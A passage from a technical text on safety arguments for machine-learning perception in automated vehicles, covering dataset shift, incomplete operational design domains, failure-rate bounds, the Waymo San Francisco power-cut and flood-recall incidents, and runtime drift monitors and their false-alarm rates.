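All of these figures come from prior-probability shift that the researchers produced by sampling. When González and colleagues produced other kinds of shift, the corrections could make the estimates worse. In one experiment they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, with 50% positive reviews in both. The iterative method was off by 20 percentage points on average, and simply counting the reports was off by 11. In another, they changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing them in only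 one of the two product categories, which also changed what a typical positive review looked like. The corrected estimates got worse, while the simple count got better because its errors partly cancelled out. González and colleagues conclude that no general method reliably identifies the type of shift. An engineer who uses these estimates in a safety case therefore relies twice on P(x|y) staying the same, once for the miss rate and once for the class frequency.

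### Writing the argument

For the stop-sign component, the top goal is that the vehicle misses at most one stop sign per 1,000 miles, and the strategy is to multiply the miss rate by the number of signs. Three statements support it:

- **Claim:** the component misses at most 0.2% of the stop signs shown to it. The evidence is the test with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images.
- **Assumption:** images of stop signs on the road follow the same distribution as images of stop signs in the test, however common the signs are.
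- **Monitored condition:** the vehicles meet at most 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles. If the number rises above a warning level somewhat below 500, the operator changes the routes or lowers the alarm threshold, using a setting whose miss rate and false-alarm rate the developers have already measured on the test data.

The assumption that P(x|y) stays the same is the weakest of the three. A town with more stop signs probably also has more narrow streets and parked cars, so a larger share of its signs is partly hidden. The class is then both more common and harder to recognise. González and colleagues say that this assumption is difficult to fulfil or verify in practice. They describe a similar problem in ecology, where researchers count plankton in groups of several species. If one species multiplies, the group looks different even though each species looks the same.

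Their example also suggests a remedy. If the researchers counted each species separately, the change would be an ordinary prior-probability shift. Engineers can likewise divide the class "stop sign" into clearly visible and partly hidden signs, measure the miss rate for each, and monitor both shares. The assumption then has to hold only within each subclass, but every subclass needs its own test images.

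Unlabelled road images can help test the assumption that P(x|y) has not changed. Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the old labelled images to match the estimated new class frequencies, then comparing the result with the new images. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, P(x|y) has probably changed. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has not, since a covariate shift can sometimes produce the same distribution of images.

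Labelled images give a direct answer, but many are needed. Han and colleagues calculate how many it takes to set a separate threshold for each of 60 classes so that, with 95% confidence, every class reaches 90% coverage. With fewer than 74 labelled examples per class, the only safe threshold is one that always includes the class in the prediction set, which is useless. For a target as strict as the stop-sign miss rate, this minimum is in the thousands.

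The source of the sign count also matters. Counting the signs that the component reports requires no extra data, but if the authorities introduce a new sign design and the component misses it, the count falls and the monitor shows a lower risk when the risk has actually risen. Counting signs from maps of the vehicles' routes avoids this problem, but the maps need to be up to date.

### When a new class appears

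A new class undermines the claim, the assumption and the monitored condition. Suppose delivery robots start to appear on the road, and the developers of the hypothetical hazard detector have never labelled one. The developers then have no measured miss rate for robots and no earlier P(x|y) for that class to hold fixed. The confusion matrix also has no column for robots, so any estimate of class frequencies based on it assigns them to the old classes.

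The monitor may not even register a change. Let known hazards make up 1% of inputs and robots 2%, and suppose the detector reacts to a robot as it does to a harmless scene, with an alarm 5% of the time. The share of alarms is

0.99 · 0.01 + 0.05 · 0.97 + 0.05 · 0.02 = 0.0594

which is exactly what it was before the robots came. The estimated share of hazards is still 1%, although the true share is now 3%. Before, the detector missed 0.1 hazards per 1,000 inputs. Now it misses about 19, and almost all of them are robots.

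Lipton and colleagues assume that no new classes appear, so their method cannot test for them. The safety case needs a separate claim that the list of classes is complete for the ODD. It also needs a way to find new kinds of object without relying on the detector, such as incident reports or regular human review of a sample of road images.

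## Arguing safety when the operational design domain is incomplete

In the delivery-robot example, the developers' list of classes was incomplete. The operational design domain (ODD) is also a list and can have omissions. Neither reweighting test results nor multiplying error rates by class frequencies helps with an omission, because both methods start from conditions or classes that the developers have tested.

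### Three kinds of gap

Hodge and colleagues divide the problem into nested regions. The outermost, W, contains everything the system could meet in the world. C, the ODD, lies inside W, and M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers, lies inside C. M contains patches labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or its training. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies in C but outside M. A sign lies in B if the model failed to learn it because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

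Testers can find an error in B by testing enough images of the sign. Signs outside M are harder to find because the test images often come from the same collection as the training images and so lack the same signs.

The map has a fixed border around C, but in practice people draw that border by writing down conditions, and they can forget one. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, by Burton and Herd, uses the term "semantic gap" for this kind of problem: what people intend a system to do is more varied than what they specify. An ODD can therefore be incomplete in three ways:

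- A coverage gap is a condition inside the ODD that the data miss. "Public streets in Germany" includes mountain roads in snow, and the testers may have no pictures of them.
- An out-of-scope input comes from outside the ODD, but the system meets it anyway, for instance because the driver crosses into France.
- An undescribed condition is one that nobody considered when writing the ODD. "Public streets in Germany" doesn't mention floods or power cuts.

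Conditions that the ODD does not describe are awkward because its wording includes them by default. If the ODD is public streets in Germany, then on a literal reading the makers have claimed that the component is safe on flooded streets there, although they would probably have excluded floods if asked.

### Why this is not a fourth class of shift

Covariate, prior-probability and concept shift are each defined as a difference between two distributions over the same set of inputs and correct outputs. When the ODD is incomplete, the engineers do not know the whole set, even if nothing changes in operation. For example, if a town's streets flood every spring and the ODD omits flooding, the ODD was wrong when the engineers wrote it, though the data in operation may be the same from year to year.

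One could object that the set of possible inputs is known, because it is every combination of pixel values a camera can record. Images of a flooded street then have zero probability in the test and some probability on the road, which is a form of covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues classify such cases as covariate shift, and one of their examples is a car designed for US roads and imported into the UK.

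The objection is formally correct, but it does not help a safety case. The engineers have no measured error probability to carry over, just as with an untested cell. A tester also cannot use the set of all pixel combinations as a checklist.

Burton and Herd cite Dow's argument that, for a probability to be measurable, "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty". Nobody can estimate how often a condition occurs before someone has identified it. Dow ranks uncertainty from level 1, plain randomness, to level 4, where even basic knowledge of how a situation works is in doubt. Burton and Herd place unknown unknowns at the severe end of level 4 and conclude that nobody can manage this uncertainty from within the perspective of the system. Engineers have to look for these conditions by other means, such as incident reports.

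### A bound on the failure rate

For out-of-scope inputs, Kläs and colleagues derive a bound that needs no test data from outside the ODD. Let r be the failure rate on inputs inside the ODD, p the probability that an input comes from outside it, and f the failure rate on those outside inputs. Every input is either inside or outside, so

failure rate = r · (1 − p) + f · p

Testers can estimate r. They cannot estimate f, because there are infinitely many inputs outside the ODD and no way to draw a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the component fails on every outside input and f is 1:

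failure rate ≤ r · (1 − p) + p

The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), so the component gets credit only for inputs that are inside the ODD and that it handles correctly. If the failure rate may be at most T, solving for r gives the highest rate that the test may show:

r ≤ (T − p) / (1 − p)

In the stop-sign example, T is 0.002 and Kläs and colleagues set p to 0.0005, or one sign in 2,000. The limit on r is then 0.0015/0.9995, or about 0.0015. In a test with 100,000 images, the component is allowed to miss about 105 signs instead of 148.

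They estimate p from fleet data, the rate at which traffic signs have changed in the past, and expert judgement, which they want to be deliberately pessimistic. They make p a function of time that only increases, so the argument has an expiry date. A component with an upper limit of 0.0015 on r meets the target until p exceeds 0.0005. Once p reaches 0.002, no test result is good enough.

The miss rate is per sign, so p must be the share of signs the vehicle meets outside the ODD, which may differ from the share of miles it drives there. The ODD used to define p also needs a date. Kläs and colleagues count a new German stop-sign design as out of scope, but a street with the new sign is still a public street in Germany. Their numbers make sense only if the ODD means German streets as they were when the testers collected the images. If the ODD has no date, the new signs are inside it, and the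 measured r is out of date.

### Credit for detection during operation

The limit can be relaxed if the vehicle recognises some problems as they occur and responds safely. How it should respond is a question for the design of runtime monitors. Kläs and colleagues first add a method that flags outputs likely to be wrong. Suppose it detects 85 of about 200 misses in the test. At their confidence level, the detected share d is then at least about 0.30, and

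failure rate ≤ r · (1 − p) · (1 − d) + p

The limit on r rises to 0.0015/(0.9995 · 0.70), or about 0.0021. They then add a check of the vehicle's position by satellite (GPS). They assume that half of all out-of-scope inputs occur outside Germany and that the check detects 99% of those, so the detected share of out-of-scope inputs, g, is 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.495. The last term of the bound becomes p · (1 − g), and the limit on r rises to

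(0.002 − 0.0005 · 0.505) / (0.9995 · 0.70) ≈ 0.0025

Kläs and colleagues also calculate each limit for a test set in which one label per thousand is wrong. The miss counts in the table, apart from 148, are approximate and are calculated at the same confidence level of 0.9999.

| What the argument includes | Highest r | Misses allowed in 100,000 tests | Highest r with faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|
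| All inputs are inside the ODD | 0.0020 | 148 | 0.0010 |
| One sign in 2,000 is outside it | 0.0015 | 105 | 0.0005 |
| The vehicle also detects 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 160 | 0.0011 |
| The vehicle also checks its position | 0.0025 | 190 | 0.0015 |

The formula above differs slightly from the one in the paper, where Kläs and colleagues subtract r · d for detected misses. Only a share 1 − p of inputs is inside the ODD, so the correct term is r · (1 − p) · d. Their bound is too low by r · p · d, which is about 0.0000003 here and disappears in rounding. However, the error is in the unsafe direction and grows with p.

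The confidence level needs a larger correction. The limits on r and d each hold with confidence 0.9999, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.0002, and the combined result has a guaranteed confidence of only 0.9998. To keep 0.9999 overall, the engineers could calculate each limit at 0.99995 confidence.

A component with 200 misses, the number used to measure d, would fail the test. With 160 misses and the same share detected, the lower bound on d falls from 0.30 to 0.29, which leaves the limit on r at about 0.0021.

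The bound deals only with out-of-scope inputs, and the other two gaps need separate treatment:

| Gap | Effect on the bound | Treatment in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | The measured r is wrong, because the test does not represent the ODD | A claim that every condition in the ODD has enough tests |
| Out-of-scope input | Included in p | A claim about the size of p, and a monitored condition where the vehicle can check it |
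| Undescribed condition | Missing from the measured r, and from p if the estimate relies on a list of known conditions | An assumption that the ODD describes all relevant conditions, with a recorded deficit |

### The dispute over learned detectors

A learned out-of-scope detector compares new images with those from development. Kläs and colleagues give credit for the position check but not for such a detector, because developers cannot measure its detection rate without a representative sample from outside the ODD. As explained earlier, the numerical argument leaves out such detectors for the same reason.

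Developers could collect pictures from outside the ODD and measure how many a detector flags, but the result would depend on which pictures they chose. Suppose the detector flags 99% of signs in heavy snow, which the ODD excludes, and 10% of signs with a new design. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it flags 54.5% of out-of-scope inputs. If nine in ten of the out-of-scope signs on the road have the new design, it flags 18.9% there. Nobody knows the true mix, and it may include kinds of input that the developers have never seen.

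In the stop-sign example, this makes little difference, since even a perfect detector for the remaining out-of-scope inputs would raise the limit on r only from 0.0025 to about 0.0029. It matters much more when p is large. If p were 0.003, p alone would exceed the target, and the safety argument would fail without credit for some kind of detection. With the position check and the other figures unchanged, the limit on r would be about 0.0007, which is difficult to reach but possible.

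Hodge and colleagues, writing three years later, want developers to state a detector's required performance in measurable terms, as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. Kläs and colleagues say nobody can justify a figure for Y. Hodge and colleagues also report that models with too few varied examples of out-of-distribution data may do well on known kinds and poorly on new ones. Y is therefore valid only for a named collection of images. Developers can use it to compare detectors or reject a poor one, but it does not replace g in the bound.

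Another problem with a learned detector is that it learns the boundary of the development data, which is closer to the boundary of the region M on the map than to that of the ODD. It may flag a rare German sign that is inside the ODD, or accept a stop sign in France because a picture of one can look the same as a picture taken in Germany. The position check doesn't have this problem because it measures the condition directly.

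A possible middle way is to give credit for individual conditions. Engineers can divide p into named parts, such as "outside Germany", "heavy fog" and "everything else", and estimate the size of each part and the share of it that is detected. Kläs and colleagues already do this for the part outside Germany. A learned classifier that recognises heavy fog could get credit in the same way, because testers can take pictures in fog and count how many it recognises, as long as the pictures represent the fog that vehicles will meet. "Everything else" would get no credit, so a learned detector would get none for catching undescribed conditions, although that is one of the main reasons to install it.

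### What two ISO documents cover

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format of an operational design domain (ODD) definition based on that taxonomy. It defines the ODD as the specific conditions, with static and dynamic attributes, within which an automated driving system should function. For example, road layout is a static attribute and rainfall is a dynamic one.

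A shared taxonomy makes some omissions easier to see. If rainfall is in the taxonomy and a manufacturer's ODD has no entry for it, a reviewer can ask why. The taxonomy does not help reviewers find conditions that it omits, and a reviewer who checks attributes one by one may overlook a dangerous combination. According to ISO, the standard also does not cover test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them. A manufacturer can therefore write an ODD in the required format and still have no means of telling whether the vehicle is inside it, so the safety case has to include an argument that the manufacturer can tell.

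The standard applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, where a system drives itself only under stated conditions. ISO notes that the ODD is unlimited at level 5. This makes p zero by definition, but it would make the argument harder, because the measurement of r would have to represent every condition in the world.

The other document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and it addresses the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies", among other causes. The contents list of its draft includes clauses on refining the definition of the input space, deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty, and the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

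The input space is narrower than the ODD and depends on the component. "Moderate rain" describes a vehicle's surroundings. For a camera component, that rain may cause drops on the lens, reflections from wet asphalt and blurred edges around a sign. Two vehicles can have the same ODD but different input spaces because their cameras are mounted in different positions. An engineer can therefore describe the ODD completely and still create a gap when translating it into inputs.

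Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive the list of conditions from hazards, whereas the taxonomy and the input space definition don't specify how to obtain it. For an automated parking system, they start with the danger of hitting a pedestrian behind an object, trace the events that could lead to it in a fault tree, and record the operating conditions that contribute to each event, such as fog, light, road surface and speed. This gives a reason for including each condition, but it can only find conditions related to a hazard that somebody has listed.

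They also use a decision tree to refine the limits of the ODD from simulated runs. A person has to review the result because the published rules contradict each other. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, and another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it when rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour, so a car at 60 km/h in light rain is classified as both inside and outside the ODD.

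### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco shows how hard it can be to decide, even afterwards, whether a condition was missing from the description of the operational design domain. On 20 December 2025, the power cut affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

Waymo had already planned for dark traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it explains that it designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. In some cases a vehicle asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these requests early in its deployment as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

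According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California regulator, some signals were out by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble with them for the first hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and the employees took longer to answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle needed outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of these stops, the vehicle later drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

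Besides slowing traffic, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. City officials said people had to move more than 60 vehicles by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

By Waymo's account, its vehicles handled dark signals well at noon and badly at 5 p.m. The outcome at one signal depended on how many other vehicles were requesting help at the same time. If dark signals had only become more frequent, the change would have resembled a prior-probability shift, with more crossings at dark signals and more delays, but the same share of crossings with a long delay.

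An example with invented figures shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose the remote employees can answer 1,200 requests an hour, and 800 vehicles each send one request an hour. Hardly any vehicle has to wait. If a familiar condition increases by 80%, so that each vehicle sends 1.8 requests an hour, then after an hour 240 of the 1,440 requests are unanswered. A vehicle that sends a request at that point has to wait 12 minutes.

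The failure-rate formula cannot represent this, because its error m(x, y) depends on one input and its correct output, not on the rest of the fleet. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, discusses the robotaxis that blocked one another and similarly warns against treating each automated vehicle as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

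The design therefore covered a dark signal but not a city-wide power cut with hundreds of vehicles in the area. An ODD that describes the surroundings of a single vehicle has no obvious place for this condition. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain says that the company analyses demand for remote assistance in detail and can increase staffing to match. The service's safety relied on the assumption that requests would stay within staff capacity, and that evening they exceeded it.

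The evidence doesn't exclude other explanations. The sun set in San Francisco shortly before 5 p.m. that day, so the rise in requests also coincided with nightfall, when an unlit signal is harder to see. Waymo's two accounts give no hourly figures that would separate the effect of darkness from that of the number of signals. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks and treats lost contact with remote staff as part of the risk. If poor connections delayed the answers, the missing condition was dark signals combined with weak networks. Waymo's explanation to the regulator mentions only the volume of requests. That explanation is more detailed than the Axios report, but it comes from the company whose vehicles blocked the streets.

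The changes that Waymo reported to the regulator address both interpretations of the event. Waymo now monitors the assumption about demand through an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which makes the power cut a condition that vehicles there can take into account by sending fewer requests.

### Narrowing the domain

When developers find that a component fails under some condition, they can exclude that condition from the ODD. Waymo did something similar in 2026. On 20 April, an unoccupied vehicle met an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. The recall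 covered 3,791 vehicles, whose software might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it.

The software slowed down in response to the water, so the developers had given floods some attention, but its response was weak on faster roads. A full remedy was still in development in May. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, Waymo tightened the weather restrictions on its service and limited access to areas where flash floods might occur.

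A restriction like this moves the condition from r to p in the bound, which can raise the bound. Suppose a stop-sign component meets 1% of its signs in fog and misses 10% of those, which adds 0.001 to its failure rate. The makers then exclude fog, but vehicles still meet 0.2% of their signs in fog that forms during a trip. If every out-of-scope input counts as a failure, fog now adds 0.002 to the bound, twice as much as before, even though its true contribution to the failure rate has fallen to 0.0002 (10% of 0.2%).

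The makers know from tests how the component performs in fog, so they do not need the worst-case assumption, which Kläs and colleagues adopt for inputs that nobody can test representatively. The safety case should keep the fog tests after fog has left the ODD and use the measured miss rate, with its statistical uncertainty, for signs that vehicles still meet in fog. For a flood restriction, the equivalent evidence is how the vehicle behaves when a road floods mid-trip.

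## Runtime monitors and the argument after an alarm

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) helps only if the vehicle or its operator notices when an excluded condition occurs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) sorts runtime monitors into three families. The first checks the conditions of intended use, like the satellite position check in the stop-sign example. The second looks for statistically unusual inputs. The third looks for inputs that lead to failures, like the method Kläs and colleagues use to flag likely misses. Most tests for dataset shift also look for unusual inputs, but they judge inputs as a group rather than individually.

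### From a condition to an alarm

To monitor a condition, engineers must choose what to watch, what to compare it with, and what happens if the check fails. The table gives invented settings for two monitors of the stop-sign component. One tracks the share of signs that vehicles meet at night. In the covariate-shift example, this share must stay at or below 20%. The other compares the brightness of new images with that of the test images.

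| Part | Night-share monitor | Brightness monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity watched | Time of day at each sign | Average brightness of each image |
| Reference | The 20% limit, from the measured miss rates | Brightness of 10,000 test images |
| Test statistic | Share of signs at night | Largest gap between the two cumulative distributions |
| Window | Last 1,000 signs | Last 200 images |
| Alarm threshold | 18%, to allow for sampling error | 0.116, which chance alone exceeds in 1% of tests |
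| Response | Operator moves deliveries to daytime | Engineers label a sample of recent images |

The night-share threshold comes from the safety target, but the brightness threshold reflects only how much two random samples usually differ, so it has no connection to the miss rate.

### Comparing new images with old ones

The brightness monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, a two-sample test that measures how plausible it is that two sets of data come from the same distribution. For every brightness value, the test calculates the share of images in each set at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

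Suppose night images are always darker than day images and the night share rises from 10% to 20%. The largest difference is then about 0.10, below the threshold of 0.116. A window of 200 images would usually miss this change, even though the change uses up the whole safety margin. With 1,000 images the threshold falls to about 0.054, and the test would almost always detect the change.

The KS test compares one number per image. Engineers can compare many features at once with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the average features of the two sets. They can also test the model's outputs, such as its confidence scores, but this only detects changes that alter those outputs. Tests on inputs cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the images the same.

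SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses distances of this kind to judge whether a classifier's output is trustworthy at runtime. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, apply it to traffic signs in a simulated platoon, where automated vehicles follow a human-driven one. The method works in four steps:

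1. The classifier assigns the image to a class, such as "speed limit 60".
2. SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of the training images for that class, separately for red, green and blue. It uses the predicted class because nobody knows the true one at runtime. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
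3. It estimates by repeated resampling how often chance would produce a distance at least as large.
4. If that probability is 0.01 or less for any colour, it flags the image as unreliable. A wider risk model then favours a fallback to a simpler cruise-control mode.

In one case the classifier read an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h, and SafeML flagged the image. Without SafeML, misread signs could leave "fully safe" as the most probable state of the system. The published table covers only ten cases. SafeML flagged eight of them, including two that the classifier had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the full test set. The false-alarm rate matters because a single image usually has a narrower range of pixel values than thousands of training images, so SafeML may flag ordinary images too.

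### Detection, delay and false alarms in recent evaluations

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm for four of them. The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of records in fixed bins. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones.

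| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI does badly on small batches because its usual alarm threshold of 0.2 ignores the batch size. With ten bins, chance alone gives a PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n records, which is 0.18 when n is 50. Singh's data also had 14 features, each of which could set off a false alarm.

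A monitor that gives few false alarms can still miss real shifts. When Singh shifted the age of the people in the records by up to 20 years, the KS test detected up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. The KS test also gave fewer false alarms than the average of 1.5 in 30 days expected from a single test at the 5% level. A team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate of its own monitor and not rely on the nominal level or a published figure.

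Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS monitor on classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. Each of 800 runs contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones from a different source. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes while raising no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts, ranging from about 24 to 94 across combinations of classifier and shift. On more varied traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high until Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative data.

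Larger windows help detect weak shifts. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that detection rates generally rise with window size for two common software packages. The delay it reports excludes the time needed to fill the window, because that time depends on how fast data arrive. A vehicle that meets 20 stop signs a day needs 50 days to fill a window of 1,000. A fleet of 100 such vehicles needs half a day, but a dirty lens on one vehicle may go unnoticed in the pooled data.

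### Testing every day

Suppose a team runs a test for shift at the 1% significance level once a day, and the data distribution never changes. The team should expect 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. If a real shift happens every two years and the test always detects it, about seven in eight alarms are still false. If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 runs its own test, the operator gets about ten false alarms a day. People may then start to dismiss alarms, as in the hazard-detector example.

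The team could use a stricter level. A daily test needs a level of about 0.00027 to average one false alarm in ten years. The brightness monitor would then need either a threshold of 0.151 or, to keep the threshold at 0.116, a window of about 340 images instead of 200. False alarms would be rarer, but one would still happen eventually.

Sequential tests can limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use one that works like a series of bets. It starts with a notional wealth of 1. For each new image, it calculates where a score, such as the model's uncertainty, ranks among the reference scores, as a number p between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the wealth by

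1 + η · (p − 1/2)

where η is the size and direction of the bet, which the test sets before the image arrives. Without a shift, p averages one half and no bet makes money on average. A theorem by Ville then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, however often the test runs. After a shift, the wealth grows. If η is 1 and every new rank is 0.8, the wealth increases by 30% per image and passes 20 after 12 images.

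In practice, the ranks come from a limited reference set, so Liu and colleagues apply a penalty to each bet for the possible error. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.043, and the test cannot reliably detect a shift that moves the average rank by less than this. In the brightness example, doubling the night share from 10% to 20% moves it by 0.05. With 1,000 reference images, even the best constant bet would need about 11,000 images to reach the alarm threshold of 20, but with 10,000 reference images it would need only about 430. The risk that the reference set is unrepresentative also adds to the false-alarm probability, which can reach nearly 10%.

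Lifelong control lengthens the delay in detecting late shifts. Liu and colleagues prove that this delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the shift, whatever the method. Earlier versions of the test did worse because they lost wealth on useless bets before the shift. When heavily corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones in an experiment, the new test had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that another betting test produced no false alarms in its experiments, with a delay about 20% longer.

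These guarantees assume that images are independent draws from the reference distribution. Road images violate this assumption because consecutive frames resemble each other and the light changes through the day. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds for ordinary detectors on shuffled data, then ran the detectors on two real data streams in their original order. False alarms occurred in 68% to 99% of runs. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power. A vehicle maker can reduce the problem by counting each sign once and by including all seasons and times of day in the reference data.

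### Why a detected shift need not be harmful

If the share of night images falls from 10% to zero, the brightness monitor with a window of 1,000 images will almost certainly raise an alarm, even though the miss rate falls from 0.0015 to 0.0010 because the component works better by day. The night-share monitor correctly raises no alarm.

Leong's experiments accidentally include a similar case. One type of shift hid harmful text inside long, harmless documents, but the software cut each document to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of 300 examples, the classifiers therefore received only harmless text, and the monitor responded to the new style of writing. Detectors that track the model's errors can also raise misleading alarms. *What Changed?* reports that such detectors, tuned to raise no alarms on unchanging data, still raised them on a pure covariate shift. The alarms implied that the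 model should be retrained, which was the wrong response.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compares monitors for models that make predictions from tables of data, using harmful and harmless shifts of similar size. Its own monitor was the only one that detected the harmful shifts on most datasets and raised no alarm for most of the harmless ones. It still gave false alarms on a minority of datasets, which the paper describes as a realistic limit for monitors that work without labels.

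A monitor can instead measure harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's average loss too far above its normal level. Without labels, this loss must be estimated. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the errors. That model also learned from old data, so it needs its own argument that its estimates still hold after a shift.

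*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels a small random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is below the target, the system keeps running and may make minor corrections. If the limit is above it, the system stops predicting or hands over to a person, and engineers may retrain the model or restore an earlier version. This suits tasks that can tolerate a few percent of errors. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for stop signs is below the 0.002 target, the system would need about 1,500 labelled signs, even if it missed none of them.

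An alarm on the inputs therefore means that some evidence in the safety argument may no longer apply. The test report still correctly states the miss rate on the test images, but it is now weaker evidence of the miss rate on the road. The alarm is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an undercutting defeater. The component may be more dangerous than before, equally safe or safer. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that an out-of-distribution input does not by itself imply a safety violation, and that engineers have to set thresholds from a hazard analysis.

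The vehicle still needs a response while people investigate an alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control from the learned controller to a simpler, formally verified one. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) combines a sequential test with a similar intervention. A fallback has its own risks. If the vehicle stopped at every junction whenever the brightness monitor raised an alarm, it might cause rear-end collisions in good conditions. The safety case therefore has to show that the fallback is acceptably safe given how often alarms, including false ones, will trigger it.

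### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to connect measurements in operation to the safety case. Each SPI is a metric with a threshold, and crossing the threshold puts a particular claim in doubt. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes two kinds of SPI in the standard. Lagging SPIs count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents or driver interventions. Leading SPIs give early warning, such as a rise in low-confidence classifications. For the stop-sign component, a lagging SPI could be the number of stop lines crossed without stopping per 1,000 miles, and a leading SPI could be the night share.

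A brightness test is a poor safety performance indicator (SPI) for the claim about the miss rate, because the test can fail while the claim is true. It suits a claim that road images resemble the test images better.

Herd and Heinemann propose a way to update the confidence in a claim as results from SPIs arrive. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r results in favour of the claim and s against it:

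- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may have unknown weaknesses.

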